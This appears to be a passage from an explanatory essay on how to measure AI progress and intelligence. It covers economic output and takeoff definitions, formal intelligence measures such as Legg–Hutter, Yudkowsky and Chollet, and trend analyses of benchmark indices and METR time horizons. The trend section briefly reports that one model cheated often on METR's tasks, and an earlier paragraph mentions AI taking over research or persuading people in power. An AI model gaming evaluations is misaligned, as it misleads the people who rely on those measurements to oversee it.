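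A newer study design doesn't require anyone to work without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster, with the help of either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The ratio might differ at another level of performance. If people using Opus 4.6 could never match the Fable 5 group's final result, the speed-up at that level would be infinite.

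### Bottlenecks

Speed on one task is also a poor guide to how much more a person or a company produces. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study by the economist Mert Demirer and two coauthors, who compared developers with and without AI tools. Coding activity rose by up to 180%, but the number of projects rose by 50% and releases by 30%. Developers put more apps into the popular app stores, but there was no corresponding rise in downloads or reviews. Any of these could serve as a measure of output, and the estimated gain depends on which one is used.

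METR (2026) uses a standard economic formula to estimate how much faster coding raises a researcher's total output:

U = [βg^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here U is the factor by which output rises, β is the share of time the researcher spent on coding before AI, and g is the speed-up in coding. σ measures how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. When σ is 0, the researcher needs code and other work in fixed proportions. When σ is 1, the formula becomes U = g^β. The table shows U for someone who used to spend half their time coding.

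| Speed-up in coding | σ = 0 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 1.82× | 3.2× | 5.5× |
| 100× | 1.98× | 10× | 50.5× |
| 1,000× | 2.00× | 32× | 500.5× |

If coding gets ten times faster every year, the researcher's output almost stops growing in the first column, roughly triples each year in the second, and grows nearly tenfold each year in the third. This is a disagreement about how research works, not a change of scale, and METR tries a range of values because it doesn't know which is right.

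The formula also helps to interpret Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. With σ equal to 1, eight times as much code doubles the total output of someone who spent a third of their time coding, and multiplies it by 2.8 for someone who spent half. METR's Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard assumptions, coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of individual researchers at the company.

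Researchers can also get faster at work that isn't worth much. A developer who makes ten charts in the time one used to take is ten times as fast, but colleagues may have wanted only two. For this reason, METR (2026) surveyed people about value and speed separately, defining value by what respondents, their team or their leadership would find valuable.

Economic output can miss progress entirely when buyers require a minimum standard of quality. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own staff's work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two models at the top of its capabilities index. A firm that bought only finished work of that standard would pay nothing for any of the six, but might pay a great deal for a slightly better model.

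### Adding up goods whose prices change

To compare output in different years, statisticians have to add up unlike goods, weighting each by its price. When prices change a lot, the result depends on which year's prices they use. Economists call this the index-number problem.

A hypothetical economy produces only haircuts and reports written by AI. Haircuts cost $10 each, and people buy 90 of them every year. In the first year, reports cost $10 each and people buy 10. In the second year, reports cost $1 each and people buy 800.

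| Method | Year 1 | Year 2 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each year at its own prices | $1,000 | $1,700 | 70% |
| Both years at year 1 prices | $1,000 | $8,900 | 790% |
| Both years at year 2 prices | $910 | $1,700 | 87% |

With the same undisputed prices and quantities, the economy grew by either 87% or 790%, depending on the method. Each method yields a ratio scale, but the ratios differ. The US national accounts use the geometric mean of the two growth factors, which here gives about 308%. This is a sensible compromise, but it gives no reason to think that the economy "really" grew fourfold.

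The problem is worse for new goods, because they have no earlier price. In 1940 the economist John Hicks suggested using the lowest price at which nobody would have bought the good. Estimating that price means guessing what people would have done in a market that never existed. The alternative is to count a good only once it is on sale, which misses the gain from its introduction.

Some of AI's most impressive results are never sold. Carollo and colleagues cite the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as an example of AI speeding up research. Anyone can use the theorem for free. National accounts usually value a company's own research by what it costs, so if AI finds a similar proof for a tenth of the money, it will count as a tenth of the output.

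### Takeoff measured by doublings of world output

Despite these problems, one of the best-known definitions in the debate about an intelligence explosion uses economic output. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, which is closer to the recent pace, doubling takes about 23 years.

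If output grows by 10%, 20%, 25%, 30% and then 100% in successive years, it more than doubles in the four years before the final one, so the takeoff is slow. If growth is instead 3%, 3%, 10%, 30% and then 100%, output rises by only about 52% in the first four years, and the takeoff is fast. Even the slow takeoff would be far faster than anything in economic history.

The definition doesn't refer to intelligence, so it can be applied without deciding what twice as much intelligence would be. But it does need a measure of output that gives "doubled" a single meaning. In the economy of haircuts and reports, output doubled within a year at the old prices but not at the new ones. Choosing an index in advance would settle such cases, though only by convention.

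Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that the most important point is the one after which people can no longer do much to change how AI turns out, and that this point could come before GDP accelerates. An AI system doesn't have to be sold throughout the economy to take over AI research inside one company, break into computer networks or persuade people in power.

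Christiano expects a slow takeoff mainly because he thinks somewhat weaker AI will come before extremely powerful AI, and people will have strong incentives to use the weaker AI. This argument is good if companies can adopt new models quickly. The longer adoption takes compared with the time between generations of AI, the less of each generation's ability will appear in GDP before the next arrives. The small productivity effects found so far, in a year when AI solved a famous mathematical problem, fit Kokotajlo's objection, but they don't establish that anything decisive will happen before output accelerates.

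### Straight lines in economic data

Economists also disagree about the shape of growth in their own data. Most growth theory assumes that productivity grows exponentially. In *Additive Growth* (2022), the New York University economist Thomas Philippon found that a straight line fits better for the United States and many other countries. He studied total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital that produce it. On his account, it rises by roughly the same amount each year, apart from rare breaks when the line gets steeper. Percentage growth would then fall steadily, so economists should expect the slowdown that has puzzled them.

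Even this straight line depends partly on a convention. Economists often write output as

Y = AK^α L^(1−α)

where K is capital, L is labour, α is about a third, and A is total factor productivity. They can also write it as Y = K^α (BL)^(1−α), where B is the productivity of labour alone. The two equations give the same output whenever B = A^(1/(1−α)), which is A^1.5 if α is exactly a third. If A rises evenly through 1, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6, B goes through 1, 1.31, 1.66 and 2.02, in steps that keep getting bigger. Percentage growth falls in both versions, from 20% to 14% for A and from 31% to 22% for B. Philippon's case against exponential growth therefore survives the change, as it would on any log-interval scale, but the claim that productivity rises by equal amounts does not.

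## Mathematical definitions of intelligence

Measures of intelligence based on prices, test questions or opponents change when those things change. Some researchers have tried to avoid this by defining intelligence mathematically for any possible agent. Most of these definitions still have to combine performance on many different problems into one number.

### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) started from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They didn't want a relative score like IQ, because some machines might perform many orders of magnitude better than others.

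In their formal version, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The environment can be a game, a puzzle or anything else that a computer could simulate, and its rewards never add up to more than 1. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ,π)

The sum runs over every such environment μ. V(μ,π) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed computer called the reference machine. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments get the most weight.

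Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. An intelligence test might ask for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits all four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but testers accept only 10, which follows from a simpler rule. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the weights. Some choice of weights is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments can't all have the same positive weight if the sum is to be finite.

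Suppose there are only three environments, with unrealistically short programs. In the first, the agent earns a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one. In the second, it guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and in the third it plays chess.

| Environment | Program length | Weight | Random agent | Chess program | General learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating game | 1 bit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 |
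| Coin game | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Chess | 4 bits | 0.0625 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| **Universal intelligence** | | | **0.33** | **0.06** | **0.51** |

The chess program plays perfectly but comes last because it can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter expect the same of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, and consider this a good feature of a measure of general intelligence. If the shortest program for chess had a realistic length, such as 1,000 bits, perfect play would add at most 2^(−1000) to the score, a decimal with about 300 zeros before its first nonzero digit.

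### Growth towards a maximum

The weights add up to at most 1, and so do the rewards in each environment, so Υ can't exceed 1. An agent that scores above 0.5 therefore can't double its score. If the growth of machine intelligence means growth in Υ, it can't be exponential forever.

The agent with the highest score is AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI considers every environment consistent with its experience, weights them by simplicity, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, because no program can compute K for every environment.

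Suppose AIXI scores 0.8 and four successive machines score 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75. The gains shrink from 0.2 to 0.1 to 0.05, so progress measured by score is slowing. But the gap to AIXI halves each time, from 0.4 to 0.05, so its reciprocal doubles, from 2.5 to 5, 10 and 20. The reciprocal ranks the machines in the same order and has no upper limit. Using a version of the measure that discounts later rewards, Leike and Hutter point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that a machine can come as close to AIXI as one likes by storing AIXI's first moves in a long enough table. The reciprocal could therefore keep doubling for ever, even if each machine were just a longer table than the last.

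A gain of 0.1 in Υ on its original scale always means 0.1 more expected reward when environments are drawn at random according to their weights. This is a good reason to treat equal gains in Υ as equal gains in intelligence, provided that equal increases in reward represent equal increases in success.

Percentage growth is harder to defend, because a score of zero doesn't mean zero intelligence. No agent can score zero, since one environment gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. An agent that tries to lose gets the lowest score, and Leike and Hutter note that losing as badly as possible is as hard as winning. They consider it natural to choose the weights so that an agent acting at random scores ½. If a machine then improves from 0.55 to 0.6, its score rises by 9%, but its lead over the random agent doubles.

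### A change of reference machine

These numbers all assume a particular reference machine. Legg and Hutter call K "nearly independent" of that choice because any universal computer can run another's programs with a translator of fixed length. But an environment's weight depends exponentially on K, so if the translator is 20 bits long, switching machines can change the weight by a factor of about a million.

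In the example with three environments, suppose that on another machine the shortest program for chess is 1 bit long and the shortest for the alternating game is 4 bits long. The chess program now scores 0.5, the general learner 0.2 and the random agent 0.11. The chess program has moved from last to first, although no agent has changed.

Leike and Hutter proved that for any agent, including AIXI, some choice of weights gives a score close to zero. For example, an environment can give zero reward forever if the agent starts with AIXI's first action, and the maximum reward forever if it starts with any other. If this environment has a weight of 0.999 and all the others share the remaining 0.001, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. No agent scores in between, so machine intelligence could never grow gradually from low to high on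 this scale. Leike and Hutter also proved that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, a reference machine can be chosen that puts its score as close to the maximum as desired.

The rigged weights are not far from the original ones in terms of Kolmogorov complexity. Cutting the weight of every other environment a thousandfold is equivalent to making its program 10 bits longer. When the task is only to predict a sequence, a change like this adds at most a fixed number of errors. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), explains that AIXI can have no such guarantee, because an agent that acts may never try the action that would correct its mistaken assumptions.

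Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their examples are unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One could require a short translator to and from some standard computer, but then someone has to choose the standard. Hibbard (2011) had already shown, in *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, that the measure is biased unless one restricts the choice of machine. He also proved a "no free lunch" result for a simplified, finite version. Such results show that no method beats any other when all possible problems count equally, so differences in intelligence appear only once someone decides that some problems matter more.

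Researchers could agree on a machine, which would give Υ a definite value for each agent. Choosing a machine would be like choosing which year's prices to use when measuring economic output. The choice would matter more than the one between Celsius and Fahrenheit because it can affect which agent counts as more intelligent, as well as how fast intelligence grows.

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) notes that the measure cannot be calculated exactly, which makes it hard to build a practical test. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) compares agents without giving them numerical scores, in effect counting each environment as a vote for whichever of two agents did better in it. This avoids some arbitrary numbers but leaves only an ordinal scale.

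### Optimization power in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky's measure doesn't require rewards, only a ranking of outcomes. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, a 2008 blog post, Yudkowsky asks how likely a random process would be to produce an outcome at least as good, by the agent's own preferences, as the one the agent achieved. If that probability is p, the agent's optimization power is

−log₂ p

(Bostrom uses "optimization power" differently, for the effort that goes into improving an AI system.)

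Suppose a lock has 1,024 combinations and only one opens it. A random guess succeeds with probability 1/1,024, so opening the lock takes 10 bits of optimization power. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, an agent achieves the second-best of eight outcomes. A random outcome would be at least that good with probability 2/8, or ¼, so the agent's optimization power is 2 bits.

Like an IQ score, this number is calculated from a rank in a population, but the population consists of random outcomes, and a logarithm converts the rank into a score. The worst outcome scores a true zero, because every outcome is at least as good as it. Bits from independent problems add up, so if opening one lock takes 10 bits, opening two independent locks takes 20.

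Bits are logarithms, so the same progress can be linear in bits and exponential in improbability. Suppose the best designs AI produces are one in a thousand this year, one in a million next year and one in a billion the year after. Optimization power grows linearly, by about 10 bits a year, while the improbability of the designs grows exponentially. If the number of bits doubled every year, from 10 to 20, 40 and 80, the fourth year's design would be about one in 10²⁴. As with training loss, the fact that bits add up doesn't show that each one represents the same amount of intelligence.

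The number of bits also depends on the baseline, the random process one compares the agent with. Suppose engineers produce only designs in the best millionth, each with equal probability. A machine that improves from 30 bits to 40 against random designs improves from about 10 bits to 20 against the engineers. The gain is 33% with the first baseline and 100% with the second. Yudkowsky thinks some people saw no progress in AI because they used a baseline like the second, so they gave machines no credit for solutions that any human would find obvious.

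Other baselines also change the shape of the growth curve. In this table, the same four outcomes improve every year, and only the chance of getting them at random differs.

| Year | Chance of doing as well, baseline A | Bits | Chance of doing as well, baseline B | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 3 | 1/16 | 4 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 4 | 1/256 | 8 |

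The growth is linear with one baseline and exponential with the other. A suitable baseline can produce any rising curve, so unless there is a reason to prefer a particular baseline, the measure adds no information to the original ranking. For a lock there is a good reason, since the combinations are equally likely to be right, but it's much less clear what a random scientific theory or a random company would be.

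The amount of optimization also depends on the agent's preferences. An ordinary-looking sequence of 30 coin flips represents 30 bits of optimization if the person flipping the coin wanted exactly that sequence, and none if they didn't care which one they got. Yudkowsky proposes attributing a goal to something only when doing so improves predictions of what happens enough to outweigh the added complexity.

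Commenters on the post also objected that the measure seems to depend mostly on the size of the problem. Nobody can get more than 10 bits from a lock with 1,024 combinations, so a superintelligence scores the same as a child who tries them all. A contributor to *How to measure optimisation power* said that exhaustive search gets the highest possible score because the definition doesn't mention time or resources. Another replied that an agent too slow to carry out its plans would achieve little and so score low. That's true when there is a deadline, but it doesn't distinguish between two agents that both finish in time.

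Bits add up, so a program that opens 100 locks gets 100 times as many bits as one that opens a single lock, without being any smarter. Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not as the number of bits in one domain. Turning that definition into a number would require deciding how much each domain counts and how to measure efficiency. The choice of domains raises the same problem as Legg and Hutter's weights.

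### Scores that are not real numbers

Bill Hibbard proposed a measure based on a guessing game. In each round, a predictor and an evader, both computer programs, choose 0 or 1 at the same time. The predictor tries to match the evader's choice, and the evader tries to avoid a match. The predictor wins if, from some round onward, it matches the evader every time.

An evader that does more computation before each choice is harder to predict. To defeat every evader whose running time stays below a given limit, a predictor can simulate a growing list of programs and follow the first one that fits the evader's choices so far. Each wrong program causes at most one wrong prediction. A higher limit lets the predictor defeat more evaders. Hibbard therefore scored a predictor by how fast this limit can grow during the game with the predictor still defeating every evader that stays below it.

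The original score is a position in a standard list of increasingly fast-growing functions. A predictor that scores 8 can defeat every evader that the eighth function outgrows. Alexander and Hibbard (2021) concede in *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* that one more point reveals little about how much harder the additional evaders are to defeat. If scores rose from 4 to 8 to 16, the position in the list would double each time, but that would not mean that intelligence had doubled.

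They also doubt that real numbers are suitable for this purpose at all. Suppose we could give every function a real number, so that faster-growing functions always got higher numbers and the numbers had no upper limit. There would then be functions f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on with scores above 1, 2, 3 and so on. Define a new function g by

g(n) = f₁(n) + f₂(n) + … + f_n(n) + 1

For each function in the series, g is larger from some point on. Its score would therefore have to be greater than every whole number, and no real number is.

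This theorem is about all functions, including ones that no computer can calculate. The running times of actual programs form a smaller set that one can list, and a suitable real-valued score exists for these. But the score depends on the order of the list, as Hibbard's original measure does, so it doesn't provide a natural unit either.

One of Alexander and Hibbard's alternatives uses ordinal numbers, which continue the counting numbers beyond infinity. (These are unrelated to ordinal scales.) The first ordinal after 1, 2, 3 and so on is ω, followed by ω + 1. They pair ordinals with functions as follows:

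| Function of n | Ordinal |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5 |
| n | ω |
| n + 1 | ω + 1 |
| 2n | ω·2 |
| n² | ω² |
| nⁿ | ω^ω |

Suppose the best predictor's score rises from ω to ω² in a year. The gain is the ordinal that one must add to ω to get ω². Because ω + ω² = ω², the gain equals the entire new score, even though the score started at ω. There is also no average monthly gain, because no ordinal multiplied by 12 gives ω², so the score has no growth rate in the ordinary sense.

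Another option is the hyperreal numbers, which include infinite quantities and do allow division. On this scale, each function stands for its own growth rate. Going from n² to 2n² is 100% growth, but going from n² to n³ multiplies the score by n, which is infinite here, so no finite number of doublings could produce the same increase. The scale also depends on a free ultrafilter, which settles comparisons between functions when neither is always ahead. Mathematicians can prove that free ultrafilters exist but can't construct one.

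An explosion would mean something different on these scales. Hyperbolic growth passes every finite level, and the real numbers have no levels beyond those. On a scale of ordinals, a machine that passed every finite level would only have reached ω, the score for one of the slowest-growing functions in the table.

Alexander and Hibbard suggest that real numbers might be inadequate for measuring intelligence in general. They imagine an endless sequence of machines, each significantly more intelligent than the last, and another machine more intelligent than all of them. If "significantly" means by at least one point, that final machine's score would have to exceed every real number. But real numbers can represent the same ranking if the gaps shrink, with the sequence scoring ½, ¾, ⅞ and so on, and the final machine scoring 1. The argument therefore works only if the steps in intelligence never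 shrink below some minimum size, which is the kind of fact a scale is supposed to establish.

Even if one accepts the measure, an AI company would struggle to plot it, because no finite number of rounds can show that a predictor will be right forever. The definition also ignores how long the predictor takes, so a predictor made a thousand times faster would get the same score. Alexander and Hibbard present skill at this game only as an approximation to general intelligence, and say one could just as well tell an AI system to play chess and use its Elo rating.

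### Learning from less

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, objects to measuring intelligence by skill at all. An AI system can become very good at a task through enough practice or built-in knowledge. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Roughly, each task contributes

value × skill × generalization difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

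and the system's intelligence is the average over a chosen set of tasks. Prior knowledge is the share of the information in the task's shortest solution that the system has at the start. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning, on the same scale. Generalization difficulty, which lies between 0 and 1, is high when the solution differs a lot from anything that the system's training and starting knowledge would suggest.

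Suppose two systems learn the same task to the same standard. The value and skill terms are both 1, the difficulty is 0.6, and both systems start with prior knowledge of 0.2. One needs experience of 0.6 and scores 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The other needs only 0.2 and scores 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. By this definition the second system is twice as intelligent, and "twice" has a clear meaning because the system reaches the same skill with half the total information. This comparison, like effective compute, holds performance fixed and measures what is needed to reach it.

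When intelligence is measured over more than one task, its growth rate depends on how the tasks are weighted. If a new system scores twice as high as the old one on one task and four times as high on another, and the old system's scores were equal, its intelligence has tripled if the tasks have equal weight. If the first task has 90% of the weight, it has grown 2.2-fold. Any weights give a figure between 2 and 4 in this example, but if the new system learned one task more efficiently and the other less efficiently, the weights would determine whether its intelligence had grown or declined. Chollet accepts that the weights are subjective and would, for example, give none to tasks irrelevant to people when measuring human-like intelligence.

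The score can also have an upper limit. In the example, if prior knowledge stays at 0.2 and difficulty at 0.6, the highest possible score is 3, for a system that needs no experience. The better system, which scores 1.5, could double its score only once more.

The terms in the formula are also hard to measure, because they all rely on the length of the shortest program, which no general method can calculate and which depends somewhat on the reference machine. Chollet considers it impractical to measure prior knowledge fully, and recommends comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge. Efficiency could be measured in computation, time or energy instead of information. A system that learned from half as many examples as another but used ten times the energy would be more intelligent by one measure and less intelligent by another.

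*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but questions whether intelligence is only that. The distinction matters for an intelligence explosion because Good defined an ultraintelligent machine by what it can do. A machine that outperformed every human at everything because it had vast built-in knowledge might score low on Chollet's measure. Chollet would also compare systems only at a level of skill that all of them can reach, so his measure can show that a machine learns human skills faster than people do, but it can't compare machines with people on skills that people can't reach.

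## One history of AI progress plotted on several measures

Nobody can calculate the universal intelligence of a real language model, so a plot of recent AI progress has to use benchmark scores, indices, task lengths, compute or money. The table covers leading models from GPT-4 to the summer of 2026. The ECI scores come from Epoch AI's September 2026 data. The compute estimates, the share of METR's original tasks that each model completed, and the time horizons up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from an earlier Epoch AI data set.

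| Released | Model | ECI | METR tasks completed | 50% time horizon (minutes) | Horizon in doublings above one minute | Training compute (10²⁵ FLOP) | Anthropic's revenue that quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 36% | 5.4 | 2.4 | 2.1 | |
| Apr 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.6 | 37% | 6.6 | 2.7 | | |
| Jun 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 48% | 19 | 4.2 | 2.7 | |
| Dec 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 56% | 39 | 5.3 | | |
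| Apr 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | 65% | 91 | 6.5 | | |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 70% | 137 | 7.1 | 6.6 | $1.4bn |
| Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 75% | 289 | 8.2 | | |
| Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | | 719 | 9.5 | | $4.7bn |
| Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | | | | | $11.6bn |
| Jul 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | | 678 | 9.4 | | $17bn |

The last two horizons are from METR's enlarged task set. METR doesn't consider the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol robust, because the model cheated so often. The compute figures are rough too, and GPT-5's could be anywhere from 2 to 20.

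### The shapes of the curves

The ECI is nearly flat for a year after GPT-4, climbs almost 13 points in the second half of 2024, and then rises by about 13 points a year. The time horizon in minutes stays low and then rises steeply, and 60% of its rise from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 comes in the ten weeks between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The logarithm of the horizon is close to a straight line from mid-2024, and so is the share of tasks completed, which rises by about 19 points a year. Anthropic's revenue grew by more dollars in the second quarter of 2026 than in the third.

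Splitting the history at Claude 3.5 Sonnet lets us compare the measures more exactly. That model came out 15 months after GPT-4 and just under 14 months before GPT-5.

| Measure | Pace from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Pace from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon, doublings a year | 1.4 | 2.5 | 1.8× |
| METR tasks completed, points a year | 9 | 19 | 2.1× |
| Compute, doublings a year | 0.3 | 1.1 | 4× |
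| ECI, points a year | 3.0 | 17.7 | 5.9× |
| Compute, 10²⁵ FLOP a year | 0.5 | 3.4 | 7.3× |
| Horizon, minutes a year | 10 | 105 | 10× |

Progress sped up on every measure, by a factor of 1.8 to 10. The ECI figure is especially uncertain because few benchmarks cover GPT-4, and the 90% interval for its score runs from 120.8 to 130.1. If the true score was at the bottom of that range, progress on the ECI sped up by a factor of only 2.4.

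The horizon and its logarithm differ only by a rescaling, and the share of tasks completed is very nearly a rescaling of them too. In Epoch AI's data, the horizon and the share of tasks rank 33 models in the same order, except for a few near GPT-4's level whose shares are a percentage point apart. So the hockey stick and the two nearly straight lines all describe the same test results.

The ECI and the horizon sometimes rank models differently, so the ECI is not just a rescaling of the horizon. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are level on the ECI, but Opus 4.5's horizon is twice as long. Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) scores four points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the ECI but has a shorter horizon, 39 minutes compared with 56. Some of these differences may be noise, since the horizons have wide uncertainty intervals. But Claude models also did better on a separate programming test than their ECI scores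 predicted, so part of the difference is probably real.

Ranking the models by training compute gives yet another order. DeepSeek-R1, a model from January 2025, used about a fifth of GPT-4's estimated compute but scores 13 points higher on the ECI.

### Epoch AI's tests for a speed-up

Comparing three hand-picked models is a crude way to look for acceleration. Epoch AI first tested for it systematically with 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which were on the frontier. The researchers fitted two straight lines that met at a break, tried 5,000 dates for the break, and chose the one with the smallest errors, 8 April 2024. The best ECI score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 after it, which Epoch AI reports as a 90% acceleration. The time horizon gave a similar result, a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

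Two joined lines always fit at least as well as one, because they have more adjustable numbers. Epoch AI therefore compared the fits using two standard criteria that penalize extra adjustable numbers. The two-line fit still scored better on both, by odds of about 13 to 1 on one and about 6 to 1 on the other. Resampling the data gave a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up.

The interval for the date of the break runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI says the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, but OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024, after the interval ends. The slope before the break depends partly on models from 2021 and 2022, and Epoch AI warns that their scores are highly uncertain. The test also did not consider a smooth curve as an alternative to a sudden break,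 although Ho and colleagues had already noted that real accelerations might be more continuous.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight candidate curves: a straight line, a line with an optional break, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and five curves that bend upwards, the steepest of which was a hyperbola. The researchers fitted each curve to the models released up to some date, used it to predict the following months, then added the next model and repeated. A curve that only fits noise in the past data should predict badly. They judged the curves mainly by their prediction errors over the next six months.

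They did this for four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning problems. They also prepared the data in four ways, one of which filled in the days between releases so that a burst of new models wouldn't look like faster progress. The main conclusions stayed the same.

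On the first three measures, progress had sped up since 2023, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. But several of the upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well on each measure, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a precise growth rate. The data available in April also could not clearly show whether progress had sped up once, as two straight lines imply, or was continuing to accelerate, as a hyperbola implies, and this difference matters a good deal for an intelligence explosion.

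WeirdML was the only measure that a single straight line fitted best. Epoch AI suggests that the test is unlike the work developers have recently trained models to do, because models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break would be hard to detect. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can easily train models by rewarding success because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI concedes that progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

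In an update with data from September 2026, Epoch AI put the ECI trend at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models. The non-reasoning rate is lower than in the first analysis partly because the update starts with GPT-4. The reasoning line also starts nearly 5 points above the non-reasoning line, which is about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate. There was no sign of a further change in slope. Extended to mid-August 2026, the reasoning line reaches 164.5. The best model was still Fable 5 at 162.5, well within the expected range.

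The evidence for a jump is that OpenAI's o1 outscored GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model released two months later, and no rescaling can change that order. The claim that reasoning models improve more than twice as fast, however, assumes that a point on the ECI represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. The record-setting non-reasoning models run from 126 to 138 and the reasoning models from 137 to 162, so the two groups overlap by only about one point. We therefore can't compare how long each group took to cover the same range, as we could with two companies that passed through the same levels.

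The time horizon has the same difficulty. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* estimates that it grows about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. This roughly doubles the slope on a logarithmic plot, but on a plot in minutes, even the earlier threefold growth was accelerating. The post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable share of compute spending. If that's right, the speed-up was a temporary effect of a new training method.

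### A distortion the measures may share

The ECI and the time horizon both sped up in 2024. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability* that the two measures may share a distortion rather than confirm each other. Around the time reasoning models appeared, researchers also released many new benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, so they may, in Lewis's words, have started "giving reasoning tests to the reasoning models".

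Suppose models gain one unit a year in both knowledge and reasoning. Developers then change their methods, and models gain two units a year in reasoning and none in knowledge. Benchmarks that test both skills equally show a gain of one unit a year throughout. Benchmarks that test only reasoning show a gain of one unit a year before the change and two after. An index that switches from the first kind of benchmark to the second when the methods change will show the rate of progress doubling, even though the average gain across the two skills stayed the same.

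In practice, the ECI's fitting procedure would attribute part of the difference to faster progress and part to steeper benchmarks. The 1.5-fold difference in steepness between newer and older benchmarks is consistent with this. Lewis finds that it grows to about twofold when the fit omits a penalty that pulls the slopes towards zero.

METR's task set could produce a similar effect. The easiest quarter of the tasks are single software actions, most of which take people seconds, and most of the rest take much longer. A long task resembles a chain of short ones, so it magnifies small differences in reliability, as the exact-match rule did for ten-digit answers. If the longer tasks show larger differences between models, steady improvement will look faster once models can complete some of them.

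Lewis found that counting every short task Opus 4.6 failed as a pass makes its estimated 50% horizon about 25% shorter. The extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it falls to 50% sooner. This odd result fits the account above. A single curve evidently doesn't suit both kinds of task.

The timing doesn't fit this part of the argument, at least on METR's original tasks. GPT-4 completed 36% of them in March 2023, so it was past the easiest quarter. If the join between short and long tasks caused the speed-up, progress should have looked fast from then on. But GPT-4 Turbo completed only 37% a year later, so something else must have changed in mid-2024.

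WeirdML fits Lewis's and Epoch AI's explanations equally well. It is a single, relatively shallow benchmark, so steeper tests never take over from shallower ones, and it shows no acceleration. The mathematics index mixes one older, shallower benchmark with newer ones. Lewis thinks its bend may be smaller than the ECI's, but admits that this may be wishful thinking.

Lewis calls the case far from conclusive. Newer benchmarks might be steeper, and the ECI might correct for that properly. Or the older ones may only look shallow because most of the models tested on them are recent and score near the maximum.

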